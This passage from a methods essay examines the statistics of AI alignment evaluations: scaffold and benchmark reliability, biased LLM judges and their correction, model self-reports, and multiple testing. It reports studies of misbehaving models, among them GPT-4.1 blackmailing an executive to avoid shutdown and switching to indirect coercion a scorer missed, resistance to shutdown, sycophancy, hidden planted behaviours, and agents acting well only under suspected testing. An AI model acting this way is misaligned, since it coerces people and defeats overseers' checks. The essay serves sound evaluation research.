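The low figures are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, so the rankings might agree moderately well or hardly at all. Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. When they are closely matched, V_M is small, and a benchmark that easily separates strong models from weak ones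 can fail to rank the best models reliably.

A benchmark can rank agents reliably even when their scores are unreliable. If a developer claims that an agent is safe in at least 95% of situations, the difficulty of the scenarios matters, because an easy set raises every agent's score. When Hardy and colleagues counted these shifts in score as noise, reliability was lower on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. This is a particular problem for safety thresholds, which depend on an agent's score rather than its rank.

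All of these benchmarks measure ability. The algebra applies to any score, but the claim that alignment scores behave similarly is an inference. They could be less reliable, since safety benchmarks seem to measure several traits that don't rise and fall together. They could also be more reliable if, for example, a dishonest model lies regardless of the scaffold it runs in.

### Spreading the same budget

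When the ranking should hold across different kinds of tasks, the benchmark becomes another condition. With b benchmarks and t tasks on each, the noise is

V_MB/b + V_MS/s + V_MBS/(b × s) + V_MT/(b × t) + V_R/(b × t × s).

V_MB measures how much the models' relative performance depends on the benchmark, and V_MBS measures how much it depends on particular combinations of benchmark and scaffold. Only adding benchmarks reduces V_MB/b.

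Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. A separate analysis of the other 13 benchmarks showed the same pattern. Their variance estimates can also show what a few dozen runs could achieve. The estimates are roughly 0.61 for V_M, 0.27 for V_MB, 0.13 for V_MS, 0.30 for V_MBS, 0.77 for V_MT and 3.29 for V_R, all on the log-odds scale. Putting them into the formula gives:

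| Design | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 30 tasks, 1 scaffold | 30 | 0.42 |
| 1 benchmark, 300 tasks, 1 scaffold | 300 | 0.46 |
| 1 benchmark, 10 tasks, 3 scaffolds | 30 | 0.50 |
| 6 benchmarks, 5 tasks each, 1 scaffold | 30 | 0.63 |
| 5 benchmarks, 2 tasks each, 3 scaffolds | 30 | 0.67 |

Running ten times as many tasks on one benchmark raises the reliability by 0.04, while spreading the original 30 tasks over six benchmarks raises it by 0.21. The exact figures are very uncertain because the estimates of the scaffold effects are especially imprecise. The comparison also leaves out the effort of setting up a new benchmark or scaffold, which can be far greater than that of another run.

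Spreading the budget could make large evaluations much cheaper. The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost over $47,000. According to Hardy and colleagues, about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. They also drew random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark and compared the resulting rankings with the full one. The average correlation was 0.93, but the top model was the same in only 83% of samples, so a small, varied test seems better for ranking models roughly than for identifying the best one.

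Some new benchmarks would help more than others, however. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard reduced the reliability of the pooled ranking more than leaving out any other benchmark, because it separated the models best. A new benchmark that barely separates the models would add little to the ranking's reliability.

Some evidence suggests that the pooled ranking carries over to other tests. Its mean rank correlation with the models' results on four outside benchmarks was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by plain average. But each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and all four intervals for the improvement included zero.

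### Two formats, two rankings

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is the closest equivalent for alignment in the sense of behaving as intended. Six models answered 2,617 items, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. The items came from four benchmarks, which test social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's opinions), and whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). The paper's author, David Gringras, analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses after removing faulty records.

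Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, so readers can see what changed. Gringras added a sixth model, changed the statistical model, and added the sycophancy test after realising that the items registered to measure sycophancy tested factual knowledge instead. Gringras kept the factual items as a control.

The averages are precise because there are so many responses. A scaffold called map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, with an interval of 6.4 to 8.1. The drop appeared in all 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers that Gringras tried in the main robustness check. It was still 5.6 points when Gringras excluded Claude Opus 4.6, which had helped build the testing software.

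But a precise estimate can still be misleading about the cause. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the model had to answer open questions instead of choosing from a list. In a follow-up on bias and misconceptions, Gringras put the options back. Four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. At least part of the apparent loss of safety seems to come from the missing options, which repeating the original test would not have shown.

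A further experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended formats directly by having five models answer 220 questions in both. Gringras designed it after seeing the main results but fixed the design before collecting the new data.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
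| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual knowledge about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The safety scores changed by about 5 to 20 points. These differences reflect both the format and the grading, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers while an LLM judge graded the open-ended ones. A judge that was lenient about everything would have raised the control scores too, which didn't happen. But the judge may have been lenient only on the safety questions, so the experiment can't show which format is closer to the truth.

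The change of format also reversed a ranking. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple choice, but Opus 4.6 won by 75% to 60% in open-ended form. A thousand more multiple-choice questions might have made GPT-5.2's lead look certain, but a few dozen open-ended ones would have been much more informative because they could have shown that the lead depended on the format.

### Effects that cancel

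Averages can also hide large effects that point in opposite directions. On the sycophancy benchmark, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average share of non-sycophantic answers from 33.8% to 34.2%, well within the noise. But Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. More data of the same kind would only have confirmed that the average effect was small. A company planning to run Opus in this scaffold needs the result for Opus, which was already clear from 500 questions.

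Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions that the models wrote for themselves. When these mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 75% of the time, compared with 60% otherwise. Opus included such details in half of its cases and Llama 4 in a quarter. This fits the pattern, but it is only a correlation found after the fact.

### A reliability estimate from five models

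Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient for a composite of the four safety benchmarks, to estimate whether models would keep their ranks if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed. In a February 2026 post called *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a coefficient of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752, and concluded that no composite of these benchmarks had any measurable reliability and that reporting the scores separately was "a mathematical necessity". The version of the paper dated 1 October 2026 instead gives a coefficient of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

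The difference comes from removing faulty records. The most important were probably 2,000 sycophancy responses recorded under Gemini 3 Pro that came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the February post, "Gemini" gave non-sycophantic answers only 6.0% of the time, the worst result of the six models, although 89.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's direct answers on the other three benchmarks were safe. A model that does well on three benchmarks and comes last on the fourth makes the benchmarks look inconsistent, which lowers the coefficient. Without those records, Gemini had no sycophancy score, so Gringras left it out of the main calculation. The coefficient for the data before the exclusions is still 0.00.

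Other defensible choices also change the coefficient. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini despite its missing score. The interval includes zero in every case.

The intervals are so wide because the calculation depends on the variance between models, which is estimated from only five. Even if their true scores were known exactly, five values are too few to estimate precisely how much models vary in general. If the scores followed a bell curve, a 95% interval for the variance would run from about a third to eight times the observed variance. Sixty thousand responses can't fix this because they all come from the same five models.

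The February conclusion was too strong, because an estimate of zero with an interval reaching 0.752 doesn't show that a composite score is worthless. The October figure doesn't show that the score is useful either. Gringras now argues, fairly, that the interval is too wide to justify basing a deployment decision on one composite score.

In the study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. Much of the benchmark effect reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others for every model, so it matters less for rankings than it might seem. The more relevant comparison for ranking models is between lasting differences among models, which explained 1.5% of the variation, and the interaction between models and benchmarks, which explained 1.9%.

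### Evidence that shares an error

Spreading runs over several benchmarks works because their errors partly cancel, but averaging doesn't remove an error that the benchmarks share. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test all use multiple choice, and all three gave lower scores in that format than in the open-ended one. An average of the three would still differ by about 10 points between formats, and adding a fourth multiple-choice test might not change that gap much.

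As with repeated runs of one scenario, the more strongly the tests' errors are correlated, the less information each additional test adds. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of equally accurate tests gives no more information than two independent ones.

Shared errors are even more dangerous when a developer treats several passed tests as independent confirmations. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous agent. If the tests fail independently, all three will pass it only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each test's mistakes come from one fault that affects all three, such as the agent recognising a shared test environment, all three will pass it about 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often as the developer assumed.

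*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the related argument that alignment research done by AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers would tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents may also share weights, training data and training methods, so their mistakes would probably be more alike than those of different people. Agreement among ten agents could therefore be little stronger evidence than one agent's conclusion.

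The same argument covers a subtler failure, in which each result is correct but people combine them wrongly and become overconfident in the overall assessment. Treating the three tests above as independent would be such a mistake, even if the 10% figure for each was accurate. The institute's argument is theoretical and concerns research more than scores, but it applies quite directly to a self-reported score when one team writes all the scenarios and one model grades them.

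### What to add to a small test

More runs of the same scenario are most useful for questions about that scenario. If agent A deleted backups in three of five runs and the developer has tried to fix this, 20 more runs of the backup scenario will show whether the fix had a large effect. Repeated runs also show how much of the variation is due to chance. Hardy and colleagues had few repeats in their main data, so their V_R mixes chance with lasting quirks of particular models on particular tasks. Reruns are a poor use of money for testing a claim about A's general conduct once the developer has a rough idea of this variation, because results from one scenario tend to resemble each other.

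New scenarios are the better choice when the claim is about A and B as finished products. But they need to differ in substance, since 30 variations on the backup problem would mainly measure how the agents handle backups.

A second scaffold matters if the developer attributes A's lead to its model, or if customers will put the model into their own software. Adding one halves the noise from V_MS, which more scenarios can't reduce. Still broader claims need different kinds of tests. A developer who calls the score "alignment" should test honesty and resistance to misuse as well as care with files. An honesty test adds little if the developer claims only that A is careful with files.

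With only two agents, the developer can't estimate a meaningful generalizability coefficient, but it can check whether the same agent still leads when conditions change. It could run both agents on the same ten scenarios in the original setup, then with another scaffold, and then with differently worded instructions. Ten scenarios are too few to detect a modest change, but a reversal as large as the one between GPT-5.2 and Opus might well be visible enough to serve as a warning. If one appears, the developer should find out what caused it before paying for another 200 runs of the original test.

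## Whether the scorer can be trusted

New scenarios and scaffolds don't help if the grades are wrong. Agent A's 27 safe runs are those that a person, a program or a language model marked as safe, and that scorer may favour one agent or miss some failures. The developer may also have chosen the measure after seeing which one put A ahead.

### Judges that agree with people and still mislead

Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. They have people grade a sample, calculate an agreement statistic and, if it is high, run ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this practice in cases with no true difference, where a test at the 5% level should report a difference 5% of the time. Tests on raw judge scores reported one much more often. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate peaked when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90,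 which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect", and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. With pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement lowered the risk, but an agreement of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37%.

Agreement statistics mostly reflect whether the judge and human graders give high and low grades to the same answers. But a comparison of two agents depends on their average grades, and a small, consistent error can shift an average while barely affecting agreement.

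A judge that correlates better with human ratings can also be more likely to find a false difference between agents. Suppose people would rate agents A and B equally, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. One judge matches the human ratings, except that it adds 0.4 points to each of A's answers because they are longer. Its correlation with the human ratings is 0.98, but with 100 answers per agent, a standard test will find a significant difference 81% of the time. A second judge has the same bias, but its ratings also contain random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its correlation is only 0.45, but its false-positive rate is 24% because the random error makes the bias harder to detect.

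A scorer could realistically be biased toward longer answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, including bias from an answer's length or position, and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several.

Arawjo also demonstrates the problem with 860 real essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo then had six LLM judges from different companies score the same essays and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with the raters was 0.66, which counts as "substantial". But the panel's scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), largely because the judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. A researcher who took all the usual precautions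 could therefore still have published a false finding that the topics differed.

### Correcting a judge with human grades

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which assumes that the judge may be biased and estimates the bias. The researcher averages the judge's scores over all the runs, has people grade a random subset, and subtracts the judge's average error on that subset:

corrected average = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ − (1/n) Σ (Jᵢ − Hᵢ).

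J is the judge's grade for a run, and H is the human grade. The first sum covers all N runs, and the second covers only the n runs that people also graded.

In the earlier example, a judge passes 90% of agent A's runs when only 85% are safe. Suppose there are 1,000 independent runs, and people regrade 100 of them, chosen at random. They pass 85, while the judge passed those 85 and five more. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 0.05 too high, so the corrected rate for all 1,000 runs is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

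| Grades used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 1,000 runs | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| People only, 100 runs | 85% | 78% to 92% |
| Judge, corrected with the human grades | 85% | 80% to 90% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it misses the true value. The corrected interval is wider because the judge's error is itself an estimate from 100 runs. It is still narrower than the interval from the human grades alone, because the judge adds some information about the other 900 runs. The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's grades and the human ones:

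effective number of human grades = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

In this example ρ² is about 0.63, so the 100 human grades combined with the judge's scores give as precise an estimate as about 230 human grades alone. With a ρ² of 0.4 and 30 human grades among 300 runs, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 47 human grades. Arawjo considers a judge not worth using if ρ² is below about 0.2.

On the essays, the corrected test no longer showed a difference between topics (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, randomly choosing which essays had human grades each time, and only 3.7% of the runs would have led to a false finding.

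The method requires people to grade a random sample of runs that the developer did not use to adjust the judge's instructions. It can't correct for careless human grades. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per condition, so a developer with only 30 runs per agent should have people grade them all.

Comparing agents requires a separate human-graded sample for each one. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that applying one correction to several models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. Suppose agent A's true safe rate is 85% and agent B's is 88%, and the judge overrates A by 5 points but grades B correctly. The raw scores are then 90% for A and 88% for B. If the developer measures the error on A's runs and subtracts it from both scores, A still leads, 85% to 83%, although B is safer.

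Correcting a judge's scores can also show how little can be concluded from the data. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value in some settings. Three correction methods came close to the intended 95% coverage, but their intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width. A narrower interval from the same data would be misleading, even though a developer may prefer to publish one.

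### What agreement figures leave out

Raw agreement between a judge and people can be high by chance. If people consider an agent safe in 95% of runs, a judge that passes every run without reading it will agree with them 95% of the time. Cohen's κ, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is also 95%, so κ is zero. The four judges of ODCV-Bench could also agree often by chance. At least three of them agreed in 96.5% of cases, but if each had flagged 30% of runs at random, at least three would still have agreed in about 74%.

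*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic. The count is reliable because Caban and three language models coded the papers separately and largely agreed on which statistic each paper reported. But it can't be generalized to the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of the 55 contained no grading study. Several of the 26 describe benchmarks in which a fixed program decides whether the agent succeeded, so there was no second grader to compare it with.

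The broader claim that about 80% of the papers used unsuitable, incomplete or no agreement statistics is less well supported. The four coders' estimates ranged from 61% to 84%, and their agreement on this question was below the minimum that Caban recommends even for exploratory work. Caban discloses this, and also that 8% to 10% of the quotations the language models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

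Caban also proposes a formula in which the validity of a test is at most the product of three parts: how well the tasks represent the intended property, how realistic the simulated users are, and how well the grading works. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, validity is at most 0.42. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, not a theorem. It multiplies quantities of different kinds and assumes that the three problems are independent, and Caban could not find a grading value for any of the five benchmark configurations examined. The formula is a useful reminder that several moderate flaws can combine into a serious one, but nobody should report its result as a measurement.

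Agreement doesn't prove that a grade is correct. A program that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France will give the same answer the same grade every time, but, as Caban points out, it will also accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Several judges can share a mistake, so Caban recommends using judges from at least two companies. Anthropic's behavioural audit, in which one Claude model grades others, does not follow this recommendation.

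### Failures the test misses

The sensitivity of a test is the share of real failures that it catches. If a test catches 60% of failures and raises no false alarms, an observed failure rate of 3% means a true rate of 0.03 / 0.60 = 5%. False alarms push the figure in the other direction. If s is the sensitivity and a is the share of safe runs that the test wrongly flags, then

true failure rate = (observed rate − a) / (s − a).

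If a scorer has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate (a) of 2%, an observed failure rate of 3% corresponds to a true rate of 1.7%. When failures are rare, most runs are safe, so even a low false-alarm rate can account for most of the observed failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses sensitivity and specificity (1 − a) to correct a judge's scores and calculate a confidence interval.

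A perfect result is also weaker evidence if the test misses failures. After 30 runs scored as safe, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, assuming the test catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 16%.

A developer can estimate sensitivity by testing agents with known faults. The simplest test uses a positive control, an agent that should fail. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports such a check in a study of models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data. The main experiment would go ahead only if a published misaligned model reached a 15% misalignment rate under the study's judge. The model reached 24%. The judge flagged none of 400 responses from the original model. The developer of agent A could run a similar check in an afternoon by instructing a copy of the agent to delete the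 backups and checking that the test records a failure.

That check shows only that the test can catch an obvious failure. Estimating how often it catches hidden ones is harder. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models that have planted hidden behaviours and are trained not to disclose them, because a flaw that a model discloses is too easy to catch. The result also depends on how the researchers plant the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that models with a planted gender bias revealed less of it to one auditing tool if they had kept more of the original model's chat quality (correlation −0.40), while models with a planted race bias revealed more if they were more accurate in their own subject area (0.49). A test that catches 60% of planted flaws may therefore catch a quite different share of natural ones.

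The rule for announcing a finding also affects sensitivity. *CleanScore* (2026) checks whether models have an unfair advantage on the public version of a benchmark. In simulated 200-question audits with a planted ten-point advantage, its main interval detected the advantage at least 96% of the time. The stricter rule registered for making a claim detected it in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. The stricter rule almost never raised a false alarm, but when it finds no advantage, that is very weak evidence that none exists.

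Sensitivity may also fall as models improve. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), observed alignment counts only known failures, audited alignment adds those an audit uncovers, and true alignment counts all failures. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, true alignment falls from 90% to 48% as the system grows, but audited alignment can stay roughly flat if the audit catches a shrinking share of failures. This is a theoretical possibility rather than a measured trend, and the gap between audited and true alignment could close if audits improve faster than models learn to evade them.

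If an agent behaves well because it suspects a test, the record contains no failure for a judge to find. People who regrade the run will also pass it, so human grades can't correct the score. The developer would need evidence from outside the test, such as how the agent behaves in real use.

### What agents report about themselves

An agent's description of its own behavior is poor evidence of how it behaves, though asking for one takes much less work than testing the agent. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared self-reports with behavior for 25 models. They rewrote psychological questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about the advice a model gives. For each statement, they generated realistic requests for advice with two possible courses of action,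 one that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it. After human checks, 2,262 scenarios remained. Each model rated its agreement with the statements, then answered every scenario 20 times.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in scenarios where people disagreed about the right choice, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. That comparison depends on how tempting the researchers made the impulsive option. How the models ranked against each other is better evidence. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it than other models. The statements a model endorsed most strongly did not reliably predict its advice either.

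The study limited models to recommending one action in at most two sentences, and it tested their advice, not what an agent does with tools. But other studies had similar findings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) replaced human personality questions with questions about typical model behaviour, such as refusing too much. The models' answers were consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Models were somewhat better at reporting how wordy they are (0.40).

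Contreras also found that self-ratings of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A judge can therefore agree with a model's self-rating even when both are wrong, which makes it risky to use an LLM judge to confirm a self-rating.

When models score themselves, they may be describing AI assistants in general. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 compared with 0.24). For harmful behaviours, models also gave lower estimates for themselves than for a generic agent.

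Self-ratings are sometimes informative, however. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models rated themselves as far more misaligned after training had made them misaligned, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.04 for the original models. A sudden rise in self-reported misalignment is therefore worth investigating, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from a good self-rating about whether one agent is safer than another.

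### Choosing the measure after the results

A developer who tests many measures can find a favourable result even if every grade is correct. Suppose A and B are equally safe, and the developer compares them on ten independent measures, each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. About half of false positives would favour A, so the chance of at least one significant result in A's favour is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. A developer who skips significance tests will almost always find some measure on which A is ahead.

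The same thing happens when people choose among versions of a system. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting customer-support requests and drew many small samples from the results. Someone who picked the prompt with the highest score on 20 requests would have missed the best one 43% of the time.

Corrections for multiple tests make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with ten measures a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. When many comparisons use the same items, Arawjo recommends methods that account for how the comparisons are related, because Bonferroni can then be needlessly strict.

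These corrections reduce statistical power. The corrected comparisons ruled out the worst of the eight prompts in 3% of samples with 20 support requests and in 97% with 80. A developer with a few dozen runs should therefore name one main measure and treat the rest as exploratory.

Readers can apply a correction only if they know how many tests there were. They can find that number in a preregistered plan, like the one Gringras published for the scaffolding study. The plan should include its date, the scenarios, the number of runs, the main measure, the formula and the rules for excluding data. A preregistered measure can still be a bad one, and a developer can run the test privately before registering it.

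If the results are already in, a specification curve can extend the sensitivity analysis of a composite to every reasonable way of analysing the data. The developer runs all these analyses and plots the results from lowest to highest. For agents A and B, the developer might vary the weight on safe conduct from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and use both the arithmetic and the geometric mean with each weight, which gives ten analyses. B scores 0.80 in all ten. A leads in five and trails in five, with a difference between −0.065 and 0.07. The announced lead of 0.04 is one point on this curve. Because the ten analyses use the same runs, they would not be independent confirmations even if A led in all of them. The curve also leaves out any option that its author didn't consider.

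### What outsiders have found

Publishing a test's code lets other people find faults in it. Agentic Misalignment is also the name of an earlier public test, which gives a model access to company emails showing that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model resorts to blackmail. Prism, a set of AI agents that runs experiments on evaluations, studied how the wording of the instructions affected this rate.

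In one experiment, Prism removed three instructions that encouraged GPT-4.1 to act independently, not to wait for confirmation, and to consider what the situation meant for its own goals. The headline blackmail rate fell from 78% to 26%, with 50 runs in each condition. But separate LLM graders, which looked for any use of the executive's affair as leverage, found it in 96% of runs before the change and 90% after. The model had mostly switched from threatening the executive directly to asking colleagues to apply the pressure.

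The test's scorer missed this because it counted a run as blackmail only if the model emailed the executive, its response contained the word "blackmail" or "leverage", and a grader model classified it as blackmail. A developer who used this score to improve an agent could end up rewarding coercion that was easier to deny. The results show that most of the 52-point improvement came from the scorer, but they don't rule out a modest fall in blackmail, since the interval for the 6-point drop runs from about −4 to 16 points.

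Prism's graders were language models too, and one of them produced a misleading early result. Removing an instruction appeared to cut Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to shutdown from 88% to 55%, but the effect disappeared when Prism repeated the experiment with more runs and a more reliable grader.

Outside checks have also been discouraging where alignment means resembling people. Several companies sell simulated survey respondents as substitutes for real ones. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested this approach for Verasight, a firm that surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. For the latest of four studies, they built 1,000 simulated Americans from census records, added political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 real respondents, and had GPT-5.4 predict each one's answers to 16 questions.

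| Test | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Voting intention for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |
| Awareness of the US strike on Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions, Democrats only | 13.8 |

As a baseline, Morris and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 from their real respondents and measured how far these samples differed from the full set. The simulation came close to this baseline on voting intention and presidential approval, which pollsters ask about often, but not on most other questions. A company could therefore report an accurate-looking score by testing its product only on familiar questions. Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the error was systematic.

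Verasight's interest in the result is a reason to want a second opinion, though the firm published its prompts and its error on every question. A more serious limitation is that Morris and colleagues tested systems they had built themselves, not the products on sale. They also estimate that about 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error came from how they assigned political attitudes, before the language model answered anything. A company with better data could fairly argue that its product is more accurate.

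### Access and disclosure

Developers can reply that outsiders often can't run the most informative tests. An outside tester usually has only the finished product, while the developer can test early versions, remove safeguards, examine the model's internal activity and pay for thousands of long runs. Rejecting every self-reported score would discard much of the best evidence.

This is a good argument for letting developers test their own agents, but not for taking the results on trust. Partnerships can give outsiders more access but make them less independent. The polling company Gallup, for example, is checking simulated respondents from the AI company Simile against its own panel of real people. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe this as independent validation, but Gallup is also developing new groups of simulated respondents with Simile. They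 report that early results were close enough to human answers to justify more work, but they give no figures. Readers can't check this claim until the results and limitations are published, which Marlar and Ritter promise will happen later.

Disclosure can let others check a self-reported score even if they can't repeat the test. Arawjo's checklist for studies with LLM judges covers the judge's exact version and instructions, how the researchers chose the runs for human grading, how well the judge agreed with people in each condition, and the corrected result. For an alignment score, the developer should also disclose the runs themselves and a record of what it tried.

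| What the developer publishes | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| The record and grade of every run | Whether they would give the same grades |
| The judge's version and instructions, and the scoring code | Whether the scorer looks for the right behaviour |
| Human grades for a random sample of each agent's runs | Whether the judge favours one agent |
| Results for agents with known faults | Whether the test can catch such faults |
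| The dated plan and every scenario, measure and formula tried | Whether the headline is the best of many results |

Developers may train future agents on published scenarios, deliberately or not. Instead of publishing every scenario immediately, the developer could publish some and give the rest to an outside tester in confidence, or wait to publish them all until it has written replacements. Agent A's test has only six scenarios and 30 runs, so writing replacements would take little work, and a sceptical reader could go through all 30 records in a day.

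## Whether distribution measures can be estimated from few runs

A developer who replaces agent A's average with a distance or a tail measure still has only 30 runs. The switch can make the small-sample problem worse, because errors in an average balance out over many repetitions of a study, but the distance between two small samples is too large on average, and a measure of the worst outcomes is usually too small.

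### Why a perfect match can score 0.90

Alignment can mean resembling people. If half of a population answers yes to a question, and an agent also answers yes in half of its runs, the true distance between them is zero and the score should be 1.

A tester asks a yes-or-no question and collects 30 answers from people and 30 from the agent. The Wasserstein distance (the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other) is then the absolute difference between the two shares of yes answers. If 17 of the people's answers and 13 of the agent's are yes, the distance is 4/30, or about 0.13. If the next attempt gives 13 and 17, the distance is the same. The signed differences average to zero over the two attempts, but the distances average to about 0.13 because a distance ignores the sign.

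The standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.25/30) = 0.129. In a bell curve centred on zero, values lie on average about 0.80 standard deviations from zero, so the expected distance is about 0.10 and the perfect agent scores about 0.90.

| Answers from each side | Average score of a perfect match |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | 0.99 |

Adding questions doesn't correct this error. If the tester asks 1,000 such questions and collects 30 answers to each from both sides, the average score will still be about 0.90, with a very narrow interval around the wrong value. Santurkar and colleagues avoided most of this problem on the model's side by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model. A tester usually can't do that for an agent that acts over many steps.

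The bias is largest for the best agents. With 30 answers from each side and population shares placed evenly around 50%, the average results are:

| True distance | Average measured distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the true gap is large, chance rarely reverses its sign, so the bias almost disappears. But a perfect agent and one with a true distance of 0.10 will appear only about 0.03 apart, which makes good agents hard to rank. The bias also makes it unfair to compare studies with different numbers of runs. If the tester knows the population's shares exactly, a perfect agent scores 0.93 on average with 30 runs and 0.98 with 300.

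### Comparing people with people

The easiest remedy is to publish the distance between two groups of people as a baseline. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, two groups of 30 people differ by about 0.10 on average, so a distance of 0.12 between 30 people and 30 runs of an agent is little evidence of a mismatch.

A fair baseline uses groups of the same size as in the main comparison, because smaller groups differ more by chance. If the tester split the 30 people into two groups of 15, the average distance between them would be about 0.14, and the agent would look better than it should.

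The choice of test settings can matter a great deal, and a baseline doesn't correct for it. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) had nine language models stand in for 85 people on two psychological questionnaires, using 252 combinations of model, settings, personal details and ways of presenting the questions. Combinations that did well on one criterion, such as matching the distribution of answers, often did badly on another, such as ranking the participants correctly. Cummins also repeated part of a published study with 66 combinations, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A developer who publishes only the best of many combinations will therefore exaggerate the resemblance.

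### Tests, corrections and intervals

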